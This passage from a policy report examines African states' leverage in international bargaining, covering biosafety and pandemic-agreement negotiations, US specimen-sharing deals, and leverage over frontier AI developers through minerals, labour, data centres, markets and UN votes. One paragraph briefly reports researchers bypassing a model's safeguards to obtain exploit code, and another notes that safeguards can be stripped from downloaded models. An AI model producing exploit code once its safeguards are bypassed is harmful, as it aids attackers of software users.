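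The labelling rule was also weak, because exporters only had to state that a cargo "may contain" living modified organisms. In 2006 the protocol's members agreed that shippers who know what is in a cargo must say that it contains these organisms, but other shippers could still say "may contain". A farmer can plant a kernel sold as food, so this gap also weakens the control over seed.

Governments also postponed a decision on liability until 2010, when they adopted a supplementary protocol that took effect in March 2018. It lets a government order the company responsible to prevent or repair damage to biodiversity, but leaves most compensation claims to national law. African negotiators had wanted binding international rules on compensation.

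### How governments have used the protocol

The protocol has had most of its effect through national laws. A UN programme begun in 2001 helped more than 100 countries draft biosafety rules to implement it, and companies now usually apply to a national regulator under those rules.

The best-known African refusal came in 2002, before the protocol took effect. During a food shortage, Zambia turned away American maize that might have been genetically modified, although more than two million Zambians needed food aid. Several neighbours accepted the maize only if it was milled first, so that nobody could plant it. States could already refuse such imports under their ordinary power over their borders, as Zambia did. The protocol added a recognised procedure and some protection from the charge that a refusal was an illegal trade barrier.

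Tewolde's coalition won governments the right to decide for themselves whether to let modified crops in, and African states have used it in very different ways. South Africa has grown modified crops commercially since the late 1990s. Kenya banned imports of modified food in 2012 and lifted the ban ten years later. Nigeria approved a modified cowpea in 2019. Ethiopia, Tewolde's own country, loosened its strict biosafety law in 2015 and approved modified cotton in 2018.

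### Samples for vaccines

Scientists need a sample of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, to design a test or vaccine for it. The country where an outbreak begins usually has both first. Access and benefit-sharing is the rule that those who receive such samples or data owe something to the countries that supply them.

Indonesia showed that withholding samples could work. In 2006, when it was the country worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, it stopped sending samples to WHO's influenza network because it had no guarantee of a share of the resulting vaccines. This led WHO's members to adopt a framework in 2011 that uses legal guarantees to widen access to pandemic flu products, according to *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals*, a study by the American consumer group Public Citizen. The framework took five years to agree and covered only influenza.

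During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses, and African governments wanted a wider version of the flu bargain. Under Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access in a pandemic emergency to a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as they are produced. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices.

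On paper, this is a real gain. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a fixed share of production as one of the developing countries' key requests. It also says all parts of the system must start at the same time, so rich countries can't begin collecting samples under it before the benefits are in place.

But the promise covers only manufacturers that take part. For an international health emergency short of a pandemic, the article requires benefit-sharing provisions but sets no percentage. WHO would distribute the products by risk and need, so a country that supplied the first sample would get no priority for doing so.

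African states got less on technology. They wanted help to make vaccines themselves, and negotiators argued about the article on technology transfer until the final day. The agreed text commits governments to promote technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which leaves a company free to refuse. The African Group was still objecting to that phrase in June 2026, when it asked for the words to be removed from a UN declaration on HIV, according to Health Policy Watch's *Africa Asserts Itself as WHO Pandemic Agreement Talks Resume*. The declaration passed, but the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others dissociated themselves from the paragraphs concerned.

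### The unfinished annex

Governments left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that no country can sign or ratify the agreement until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex, and that the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications. African states and their allies can therefore delay the whole agreement by holding up the annex, but doing so also delays the 20 percent.

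African governments and their allies want companies to sign binding contracts before getting access, and in December 2025 more than 80 states, many of them African, submitted drafts. Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* that the EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing full obligations from the earliest stages of research, because they feared these contracts would slow research, burden small firms and encourage scientists to avoid the system. In March 2026 the African region rejected a draft annex at the start of what was meant to be the last round of talks, according to Health Policy Watch's *Tense Start to Final Pandemic Agreement Talks*.

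On 22 May, the World Health Assembly gave negotiators another year and told them to develop "legally binding contracts", which makes it harder for rich countries to fall back on voluntary promises. This instruction is probably the African side's most useful gain since the agreement itself, though governments still disagree about what the contracts should contain.

In July the African Group proposed a "federated model" in which samples and raw sequence data would stay with the country that supplied them, or with a host it chose. A scientist or company would register with WHO and accept terms of use before seeing the data, and each sample and the sequences made from it would carry a tracking number. Manufacturers would also sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The 20 percent share would apply in any international health emergency, and manufacturers would donate half of it and sell the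 other half at cost.

The EU's rival "hybrid model" also has tracking numbers and binding contracts, but it builds on existing laboratories and databases and offers several ways to access the data. The two sides disagree about whether users must register and whether they can download raw data. Public Citizen reports that more than 80 percent of the African Group and its three partners, Egypt, Somalia and Sudan, support the federated model.

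The talks have moved slowly since then. In September delegates were still discussing the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November Algeria, speaking for the African Group and its partners, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). When that round ended, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, 2026, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*). But the annex is still unfinished, and the target for completing it is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

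### Sequences can be copied

Genetic sequences are a weak bargaining chip because anyone who has one can copy it. Love (2026), who heads the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that tying vaccines to pathogen access gives poor countries no reliable leverage. When a virus spreads, a company can often get it from another country. Love adds that proving which sequence a company used may be technically impractical.

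Pakistan, speaking for its WHO region, answered this objection at the November talks. It said that finding a sequence somewhere isn't the same as getting it quickly and lawfully under agreed rules, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return. That is a good argument for having a system, but it leaves open how to make a company join one.

The 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how little time a country has to bargain during an outbreak. A Ugandan-led team was the first to sequence the Bundibugyo virus and posted the sequence on the Pathoplexus database. The team temporarily restricted the data to protect its right to publish first, but let others use it immediately for public health analysis. It made the data fully open after its paper appeared. Pathoplexus told the July meeting that this arrangement doesn't yet cover benefits from commercial use. The team could hardly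 have withheld the sequence to get better terms while the virus was spreading, because Uganda and Congo themselves needed tests and treatments.

Love would move the bargaining to the point of sale. Governments in the agreement would refuse to register a pandemic product or allow its sale unless the manufacturer had signed an access contract with WHO, so nobody would need to trace a sequence. The Cartagena Protocol works in a similar way, in that each government controls entry to its own market.

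The rule would probably be easier to enforce than the African plan. However, drug companies earn most of their money in rich countries, so it would depend on governments such as those in the EU applying it at home for other people's benefit. The federated model at least gives African governments something they can control.

### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

South Africa told WHO about a new coronavirus variant on 24 November 2021, after scientists there and in Botswana had noticed its unusual mutations. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries. The United States barred most travellers from eight, some of which had reported no cases. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report.

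South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". They hurt tourism just before its peak season, and the loss of flights made it harder for South African laboratories to get the chemicals they needed to keep sequencing. Britain took the countries off its list in mid-December and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December. Omicron had spread widely in both Britain and the United States by then.

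The travel bans give a government reason to wait before it reports the next variant. A country that monitors carefully and reports early may lose its flights, while one that doesn't monitor may escape notice until the variant has spread widely. WHO's International Health Regulations require governments to report serious outbreaks promptly. The regulations also require travel restrictions to have a scientific basis, but set no penalty for governments that impose them without one.

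Article 12 wouldn't solve the problem either, because it offers no compensation for lost travel and no priority for the country that raised the alarm. Governments have had very little reward for openness, but there is little sign that they have started to hide what they find. South Africa went on publishing sequences after the bans, and Uganda published quickly in 2026.

### American health deals

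The United States has left WHO and is trying to get pathogen samples directly from individual governments. After dismantling USAID, it announced the America First Global Health Strategy in September 2025. Countries that want American health money negotiate a multiyear agreement, often with a separate contract for sharing specimens.

Health Policy Watch's *US Ties Global Health Aid to Data Sharing on Pathogens* described a draft agreement that would require governments to share pathogen samples and sequences for 25 years in return for aid running only from 2026 to 2030. According to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data* (Zimba, 2026), the signed contracts require governments to send specimens and data within five days of an American request. The United States can pass these to up to ten outside organisations, which the contracts don't name. The supplying country may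 buy the resulting products, but only after American needs are met and if funds are available, and it isn't guaranteed any donations.

These deals undercut the African Group's position at WHO. African governments had said in the PABS talks that samples should flow "exclusively" through the common system, as Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* reports. Public Citizen lists eleven African states that have signed specimen contracts with the United States, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The American terms don't forbid sharing with WHO, but they give the United States priority, according to South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025). A company that got its samples from the United States could also develop a vaccine without signing WHO's contract.

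African governments responded in different ways and got different results.

| Government | Response to the American terms | Result by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique | Signed specimen contracts with changes | Washington must tell them when it passes samples on |
| Tanzania | Signed a health agreement | Its health minister says it has no specimen contract |
| Zambia | Objected to sharing specimens and patient data | Its health minister announced a deal in October without those clauses |
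| Zimbabwe | Rejected a deal in February | Washington ended all its health aid in September |
| Kenya | Signed health and data agreements | Its High Court declared both void |

Ghana also refused a deal in April. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) says Ghana would have had to share 25 years of citizens' health records. The article comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in American setbacks, but it quotes the head of Ghana's data protection commission, who said that ten American entities could have used the data without Ghana's prior approval.

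Zambia's deal shows that a government can get better terms by holding out. It still included 1.5 billion dollars of American money over five years, according to the minister. Zambia may have been freer to refuse than most countries because Washington also wanted an agreement on Zambian minerals. Zimbabwe objected to similar demands and lost its aid. Public Citizen suggests that African governments could reduce the damage by agreeing to supply specimens only through shared databases, which the American contracts allow. The governments would have to trust one another to do this, and each still needs money for its own clinics.

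Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute sees the same difficulty in African technology deals. In remarks quoted by ICTworks, she says coordination between African governments is very costly, so "there's always the incentive for countries to negotiate bilaterally".

#### Kenya's courts

Kenya signed its framework with the United States on 4 December 2025, along with an agreement on sharing health data. The United States pledged about $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya about $850 million. A Kenyan health official said the country had agreed to test outbreak specimens jointly with the Americans and had not negotiated a specimen contract. An early draft of the data agreement would have given American agencies access to Kenya's national health database under American law, but ICTworks reports that pressure from campaigners changed the text to apply Kenyan law.

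Activists and consumer groups challenged the agreements in court, and the High Court suspended the framework on 19 December 2025. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026 and published its reasons in October. According to allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026), the government argued that blocking the framework threatened programmes serving about 1.4 million Kenyans, and the judges agreed that some patients could die if treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria stopped.

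On 8 December 2026 High Court judge Patricia Nyaundi declared both agreements unconstitutional and void with immediate effect, refusing to delay the ruling for 30 days. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from a Kenyan health-rights group, says she found that the government had signed them without the public participation, transparency and accountability that the constitution requires. Because she objected to how the government made the agreements, it could still consult the public and sign similar terms. Meanwhile, the ruling leaves the American money that patients depend on in doubt.

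## Do African states control anything that frontier AI developers need?

African countries supply several things that the AI industry uses, including most of the world's cobalt and a lot of cheap labor. But frontier developers can replace most of these, or need so little of them that a shortage would barely slow them down. African institutions are also starting to use models that a foreign government can switch off, as the United States did in June 2026. African governments probably have the most bargaining power as customers, because American and Chinese companies both want their business. So far this has brought them cheaper and better-suited products, but no say in how developers train or test frontier models.

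### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attacks.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

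Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the reason in a letter described in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

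The Commerce Department had never used this power before. Its regulators had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, S&P Global (2026) reported.

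American organisations got access back first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced this, it was still asking the government to let more of its partners, including foreign ones, use Mythos 5.

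The US government kept the power to restrict Anthropic's models again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on the release of future models. Lutnick said he could bring back the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. OpenAI had also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. By mid-October the government still hadn't published its framework for releasing new models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders didn't know whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

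The suspension did little direct harm in Africa, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. A hospital or bank that had spent a year building its systems around the model would have suffered much more.

### Four ways to reduce the dependence

Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, sets out four options for African governments. Each has a cost:

- Require AI companies to open regional headquarters and run their models on local servers if they want to serve regulated industries such as banking. This could keep some companies out and delay useful products. An American order could also still reach a local server through the US parent company.
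- Buy from Chinese companies as well as American ones. Chinese products are often cheaper, but Abdillahi warns of political censorship and past allegations of hidden access to Chinese-built infrastructure. Governments would also still depend on a foreign power.
- Build African models and share computing power across the continent. This could take five to ten years.
- Negotiate over access as a bloc, through the AU, a regional body or the African free trade area. The cost is that African institutions move slowly.

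Abdillahi considers collective negotiation the most urgent option, because it is the only one that works as quickly as decisions about access. Negotiation seems unlikely to be that fast, since the June suspension lasted less than three weeks and the AU's heads of state normally hold one full summit a year. A bloc could agree on a position before the next suspension, but it would also need something to offer or withhold.

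Abdillahi's own historical example supports a different option. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export, so foreign customers often got deliberately weakened products. Abdillahi says these controls failed because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, Europe applied pressure as a bloc, and companies wanted to sell abroad. African countries benefited, though they had little to do with the controls' failure.

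Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the closest equivalent today, and many of the best are Chinese. If a ministry in Kampala has a copy of one on its own computers, neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off. The ministry would still need chips to run it, and the developer could keep its next version private. People can also strip the safeguards out of a downloaded model, so the open access that protects the ministry from foreign governments also makes misuse harder to control.

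### Comparing the possible levers

The table compares what African countries could withhold. The mineral shares are rounded from US Geological Survey estimates for 2024.

| Input | African share | How easily developers could do without it | Who controls it | What withholding would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | About three-quarters of mined supply, nearly all from Congo | Easily, since chips need only traces | Mostly Chinese mining companies, under Congolese export rules | Mining revenue |
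| Tantalum | Well over half of mined supply, mainly from Congo, Rwanda and Nigeria | Hard to replace in some parts, but chips need very little | Small-scale miners, traders and, in part of Congo, rebels | Miners' income, and probably more smuggling |
| Platinum-group metals | About 70 percent of mined platinum and under 40 percent of palladium, from South Africa | Stocks and recycled metal would probably cover AI's needs | Private companies, mostly South African | Exports and mining jobs |
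| Data labelling | No reliable figure | Within weeks for routine work | Foreign platforms and contractors | Jobs |
| Data-centre sites | Less than 1 percent of capacity | Almost at once | Foreign cloud companies and some African firms | Investment and local computing |
| Users | 18 percent of the world's people, but much less of its spending | Developers would lose little revenue now, but future customers too | Each government controls its own purchases | Fewer or dearer tools |
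| African-language data | Most of the speakers | Easily, except for products in those languages | Speakers, broadcasters, researchers and archives | Worse products for speakers |

### Congo's cobalt and other minerals

The Democratic Republic of Congo has shown that an African government can raise the world price of a mineral by itself. Congo stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025, when the price was about 10 dollars a pound, its lowest in years. In October it replaced the ban with quotas that allow exports of 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it mined in 2024. By the end of 2025 the price had more than doubled.

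Congo didn't need other governments to agree, because no other country mines nearly as much. It also didn't need to own the mines. Chinese companies run most of the largest ones and refine most of the metal in China, but the metal still has to clear Congolese customs first.

Congo wanted a higher price for its cobalt and got one. It didn't ask AI companies for anything, and cobalt would have given it little leverage over them. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, so a shortage would hurt carmakers long before chipmakers. Data centres can use cobalt-free backup batteries. High prices also encourage carmakers to switch to cobalt-free batteries and help Indonesia, the second-largest producer, win customers.

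Tantalum is more important to electronics. Manufacturers use it in capacitors, which store small amounts of charge, and in thin layers that stop copper from leaking into other parts of a chip. Congo and Rwanda together mine more than half of the world's supply, but they are on opposite sides of a war. Since 2024 the M23 rebels, whom UN experts say Rwanda supports, have held the mines around Rubaya, which produce about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. Congo's government can't withhold the tantalum from those mines, and Rwanda earns money from exporting the metal.

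Congo has also tried to trade minerals for security. In December 2025, as part of a US-brokered peace deal with Rwanda, it signed a partnership that favours American investors in its minerals. Congo got the United States more involved, but M23 fighters took the city of Uvira within days.

After Zimbabwe banned exports of raw lithium ore in December 2022, Chinese companies that had already bought mines there built plants to process the ore locally, because they had invested too much to leave. Frontier developers, by contrast, don't own African mines, so a government could put pressure on them only through the mining companies, refiners, chipmakers and cloud providers in between.

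### Is South Africa wasting its platinum?

Adams (2026), a South African lawyer, makes the most ambitious case for mineral leverage in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*. He says South Africa has about 88 percent of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, which the chip and data-centre industries use. It also has Africa's largest data-centre market, worth 2.16 billion dollars in 2024 by one estimate, and both American and Chinese companies want to expand there. Microsoft plans to spend 5.4 billion rand (about 300 million dollars) on South African infrastructure by the end of 2027. Huawei already has three data centres in the country and has been offering African executives its cloud services bundled with the Chinese model DeepSeek, in some cases for less than a tenth of the price of alternatives.

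Adams argues that South Africa should set conditions on foreign computing investments before they go ahead. He wants minimum terms for investments above 500 million rand, a duty to report large computing facilities, and a national AI safety institute to monitor the build-up of AI capability. He fears that if South Africa sets no conditions, weaker African countries will find it much harder to set their own later.

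The mineral part of this argument is weak. The 88 percent figure is for metal in the ground, and it appears to predate a large upward revision of Russia's reserves, which brings South Africa's share down to about 78 percent. Current output matters more to a buyer, and Russia mines about as much palladium as South Africa. Car exhaust systems use most of the palladium and about two-fifths of the platinum, while electronics use much less. If South Africa cut exports, it would therefore hurt carmakers far more than AI companies, and it would endanger an industry that employs more than 150,000 people.

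Adams would have a better case with ruthenium, a rarer metal in the same group. Manufacturers use it in hard disks, and South Africa mines the great majority of it. But the world produces only about 30 tonnes a year, which would fit in a small room, so buyers could easily stockpile it.

Platinum-group metals give South Africa some protection. When the United States put a 30 percent tariff on South African goods in August 2025, it exempted these metals, which suggests that it didn't want to pay more for them. The exemption didn't help South Africa's car or fruit exporters.

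Adams is more convincing about market access. Even without platinum, South Africa could set conditions for cloud companies that want to build there, and a duty to report large computing facilities would cost them little. However, the conditions would cover only data centres in South Africa, and frontier developers train their models elsewhere. Companies could also avoid expensive terms by serving South African customers from abroad, with slower connections.

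#### The withdrawn draft policy

South Africa currently has no draft AI policy in which to put such conditions. The government published a cabinet-approved draft for public comment on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later the news site News24 found that it cited academic journals that didn't exist, apparently because somebody had used AI to write it. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it on 26 April, three days after Adams's article appeared. He said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

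South Africa's cabinet approved the withdrawal of the country's draft AI policy in June (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026). The formal notice is dated 12 June (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026), the day the US government cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5.

The team redrafting South Africa's AI policy had a deadline of 30 November, but the policy isn't due to go to cabinet until March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). In November, officials told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*). Some members of parliament are considering a separate AI law. Meanwhile, companies can keep investing on ordinary commercial terms.

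### Data labelling

The 2023 claim that countries could influence developers through human feedback work is now much weaker. Even then, developers needed few people for it. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, and hired most of them in the United States and Southeast Asia. Sama's Kenyan workers did a different job, labelling violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter. Sama ended that work eight months early, in February 2022, and OpenAI still launched ChatGPT that November.

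Since then, developers have found ways to train models with less human judgement. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task, and software checks whether the answer is right or the code runs. The developer then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a model trained this way could learn to reason without human-written examples of reasoning. Developers also use AI models to judge other models' answers against written principles.

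Developers still need human workers, but they increasingly pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write difficult tasks for their models and the rules for marking the answers. Some of these specialists are African, and a country with many good software engineers could earn more from this work than from routine labelling. But companies can recruit the same kinds of people in India, Poland or the United States.

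Routine labelling work can leave a country quickly. In March 2024 Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped offering work in Kenya. Governments also compete to attract these jobs. After Kenyan content moderators sued Meta and Sama over their treatment, President William Ruto said in December 2024 that his government was changing the law so that outsourcing companies would not end up in court again. Stronger labour law is unlikely to change how OpenAI tests a model, though it would be worth having for the workers' sake.

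### Electricity and sites for data centres

African governments could offer land, sunshine and, in some countries, cheap hydroelectric or geothermal power. AI companies are short of electricity, but they need a lot of reliable power in one place, and about 600 million Africans have no electricity at home.

Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a geothermal data centre in Kenya in 2024, starting at 100 megawatts and possibly growing to 1,000. The full 1,000 megawatts would equal about two-fifths of Kenya's peak demand. Cassava, an African technology company, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and about 12,000 across the continent. This is a big improvement for African researchers and businesses, but frontier developers were already training models on clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

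A government gains some power over a company once the company has built a data centre in its country, because the company can't easily move it. But companies know this before they choose a location. A small country with no data centres would probably have to promise light regulation to attract one.

The United States also has a say over what these sites can do, because the most capable chips are American designs. In November 2026, the US export control bureau announced a rule intended to stop companies from getting round American chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. An African host with American chips therefore can't freely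 make Chinese and American customers compete for its computing power.

The rule also restores licence requirements for sending advanced AI chips to countries under a US arms embargo. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, is one of these countries, so it needs US permission to import the chips.

### Users and public purchasing

American and Chinese companies are competing for African users, and their governments care about the result. The Trump administration wants the world to adopt American AI. The suspension of Fable 5 set back that goal by giving other countries a good reason to look for alternatives, as Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) argues.

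Many African developers have already turned to Chinese models. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that developers choose these models because they are affordable and easy to adapt. Worldwide, people have built more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's. Developers will also switch from Chinese models to American ones. In Uganda, the makers of the Sunflower language model first used Qwen 3, but chose Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work because it needs less computing power, can run on phones and handles speech.

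This competition gives users better products, but it isn't much help to a government that wants safer ones. Alibaba doesn't charge for each use of a downloaded model, so it would lose little if an African ministry stopped using Qwen. A government could refuse to buy a paid service from OpenAI or Anthropic until it had seen independent safety tests, but African ministries make up a tiny part of those companies' sales, so the companies could ignore the demand if it was expensive to meet.

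African governments could ask more of AI suppliers if they bought together. Sidney (2026), in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, warns of "governance without power", meaning rules that companies can ignore because they don't need the market. He recommends shared purchasing standards, similar data rules and collective bargaining with suppliers. But his survey shows that these governments work very differently. Egypt runs its AI policy from the centre, Morocco follows European data rules so that it can serve European customers, and South Africa has strong data protection but has moved slowly on AI law.

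African states with large markets can already make technology companies pay. In July 2024 Nigeria's competition regulator fined Meta 220 million dollars over its treatment of users' data. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria, but it stayed after a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. In October 2025 it settled a separate 32.8-million-dollar case with Nigeria's data protection regulator. The next month, at the end of a South African competition inquiry, Google agreed to a five-year package of support for local news media worth 688 million rand (about 40 million dollars).

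Meta and Google both develop large AI models, so these cases show that African regulators can win concessions from such companies. But the cases involved social media and search, where the companies already sold advertising in both countries, and they resulted mostly in payments. No African government has yet made a developer test or change a frontier model as a condition of selling it.

A joint purchasing agreement would probably work best if it started with requests that companies could easily meet. Governments could ask to see the safety tests a developer has already done and ask for help moving their data if a model becomes unavailable. A contract couldn't override an American export order, but it could make the next suspension less disruptive.

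### African languages

Africans speak about 2,000 languages, roughly a third of the world's total, and AI models work badly in most of them because there is little text or recorded speech to train on. African broadcasters, universities and archives hold material that developers could use. A company that wants to sell a voice assistant to Hausa or Amharic speakers needs recordings of them, and most of the people who can supply these recordings are in Africa.

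Developers don't need African-language data to build a frontier model. They can use mostly English text and code to train one that writes software and finds security holes. Language data would therefore give African governments influence over products meant for Africans, but very little over the most dangerous capabilities. A government also can't take back an archive once it has published it, because data is easy to copy.

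Some African researchers are trying to set terms before they share data. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which legal scholars at African universities helped to write, lets people in developing countries use a dataset freely but asks users elsewhere to give something back. This is a sensible way to compensate the communities that supply the data. It would work better if governments required the same terms for public broadcasters' recordings, since a developer that dislikes one university's licence can often find another source. But speakers of a small language may reasonably prefer to give their data away, because a company that has to pay for it might decide to leave their language out.

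## How much can African votes shape international AI rules?

African governments control few things that frontier developers need, but they have votes, including 54 of the 193 in the UN General Assembly. These votes helped create two UN bodies on AI, and in February 2026 they helped approve the members of one of them over American opposition. Neither body can require a developer to do anything, and African governments have hardly tried to use either one for that purpose. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, most African speakers asked for computing power, skills and money, and very few mentioned the severe risks of frontier models. The United States and China have begun their own talks on AI, which include no African government.

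### Where governments discuss frontier AI

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

| Forum | African presence | How it decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 54 of 193 votes | By majority, though usually by consensus on AI | Non-binding resolutions and new UN bodies |
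| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 8 of 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Among the experts | Reports that don't prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every state | It takes no votes | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| AI summits since 2023 | A few states at first, more since 2025 | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary statements and company promises |
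| G20 | South Africa and the AU, among 21 members | By consensus | Non-binding declarations |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | About half of African states are full parties | By consensus | Possibly a treaty |

African states' numbers count most in the General Assembly. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe AI for development and a Chinese one on building AI capacity, both by consensus. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, also by consensus, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations.

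The consensus broke down when the Assembly had to approve the panel's forty members. In February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach by the UN, but it went ahead. The vote is the best evidence so far that developing countries can outvote a frontier developer's home government on AI, although the panel they secured is advisory.

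African governments also take part in some smaller forums. France brought Kenya and Egypt into the G7's AI discussions in 2026, which covered supply chains and sharing information on incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African research institute SAIIA, describes BRICS as trying to move the debate from Western ethics towards digital sovereignty and the right to development. About a quarter of the countries participating in the technical committees that write AI standards for ISO, an international standards body, are African, according to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim in global AI governance*. That figure counts only membership, and a small delegation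 may have little time to draft or contest a technical text.

### The summits and the G20

Britain's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park discussed severe risk more directly than any other summit, but it had very few African participants. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed its declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories.

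The same three countries signed the ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies separately promised there to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The companies choose the thresholds themselves, so an African government that thinks one is too high can only object.

The AU Commission signed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, as did Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and a few other African states. The United States and Britain refused. By then the hosts had moved the agenda towards investment and public benefit, and India continued in that direction when it hosted the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. African participation therefore grew as the summits paid less attention to severe risk. It would be unfair to blame African governments for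 this, because the host sets the agenda and no African state has hosted one of these summits. Switzerland will host the next, in Geneva in June 2027.

As G20 president in 2025, South Africa could set the agenda, and it created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The declaration that leaders adopted in Johannesburg that November noted a new AI for Africa Initiative but put no new duties on developers. The initiative is a voluntary scheme to help carry out the AU's AI strategy by widening access to computing power, training and data.

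The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, then took over the presidency for 2026 and shut South Africa out of the meetings. The AU kept its seat, but whatever South Africa started at the G20 now depends on the United States.

### What the Scientific Panel reported

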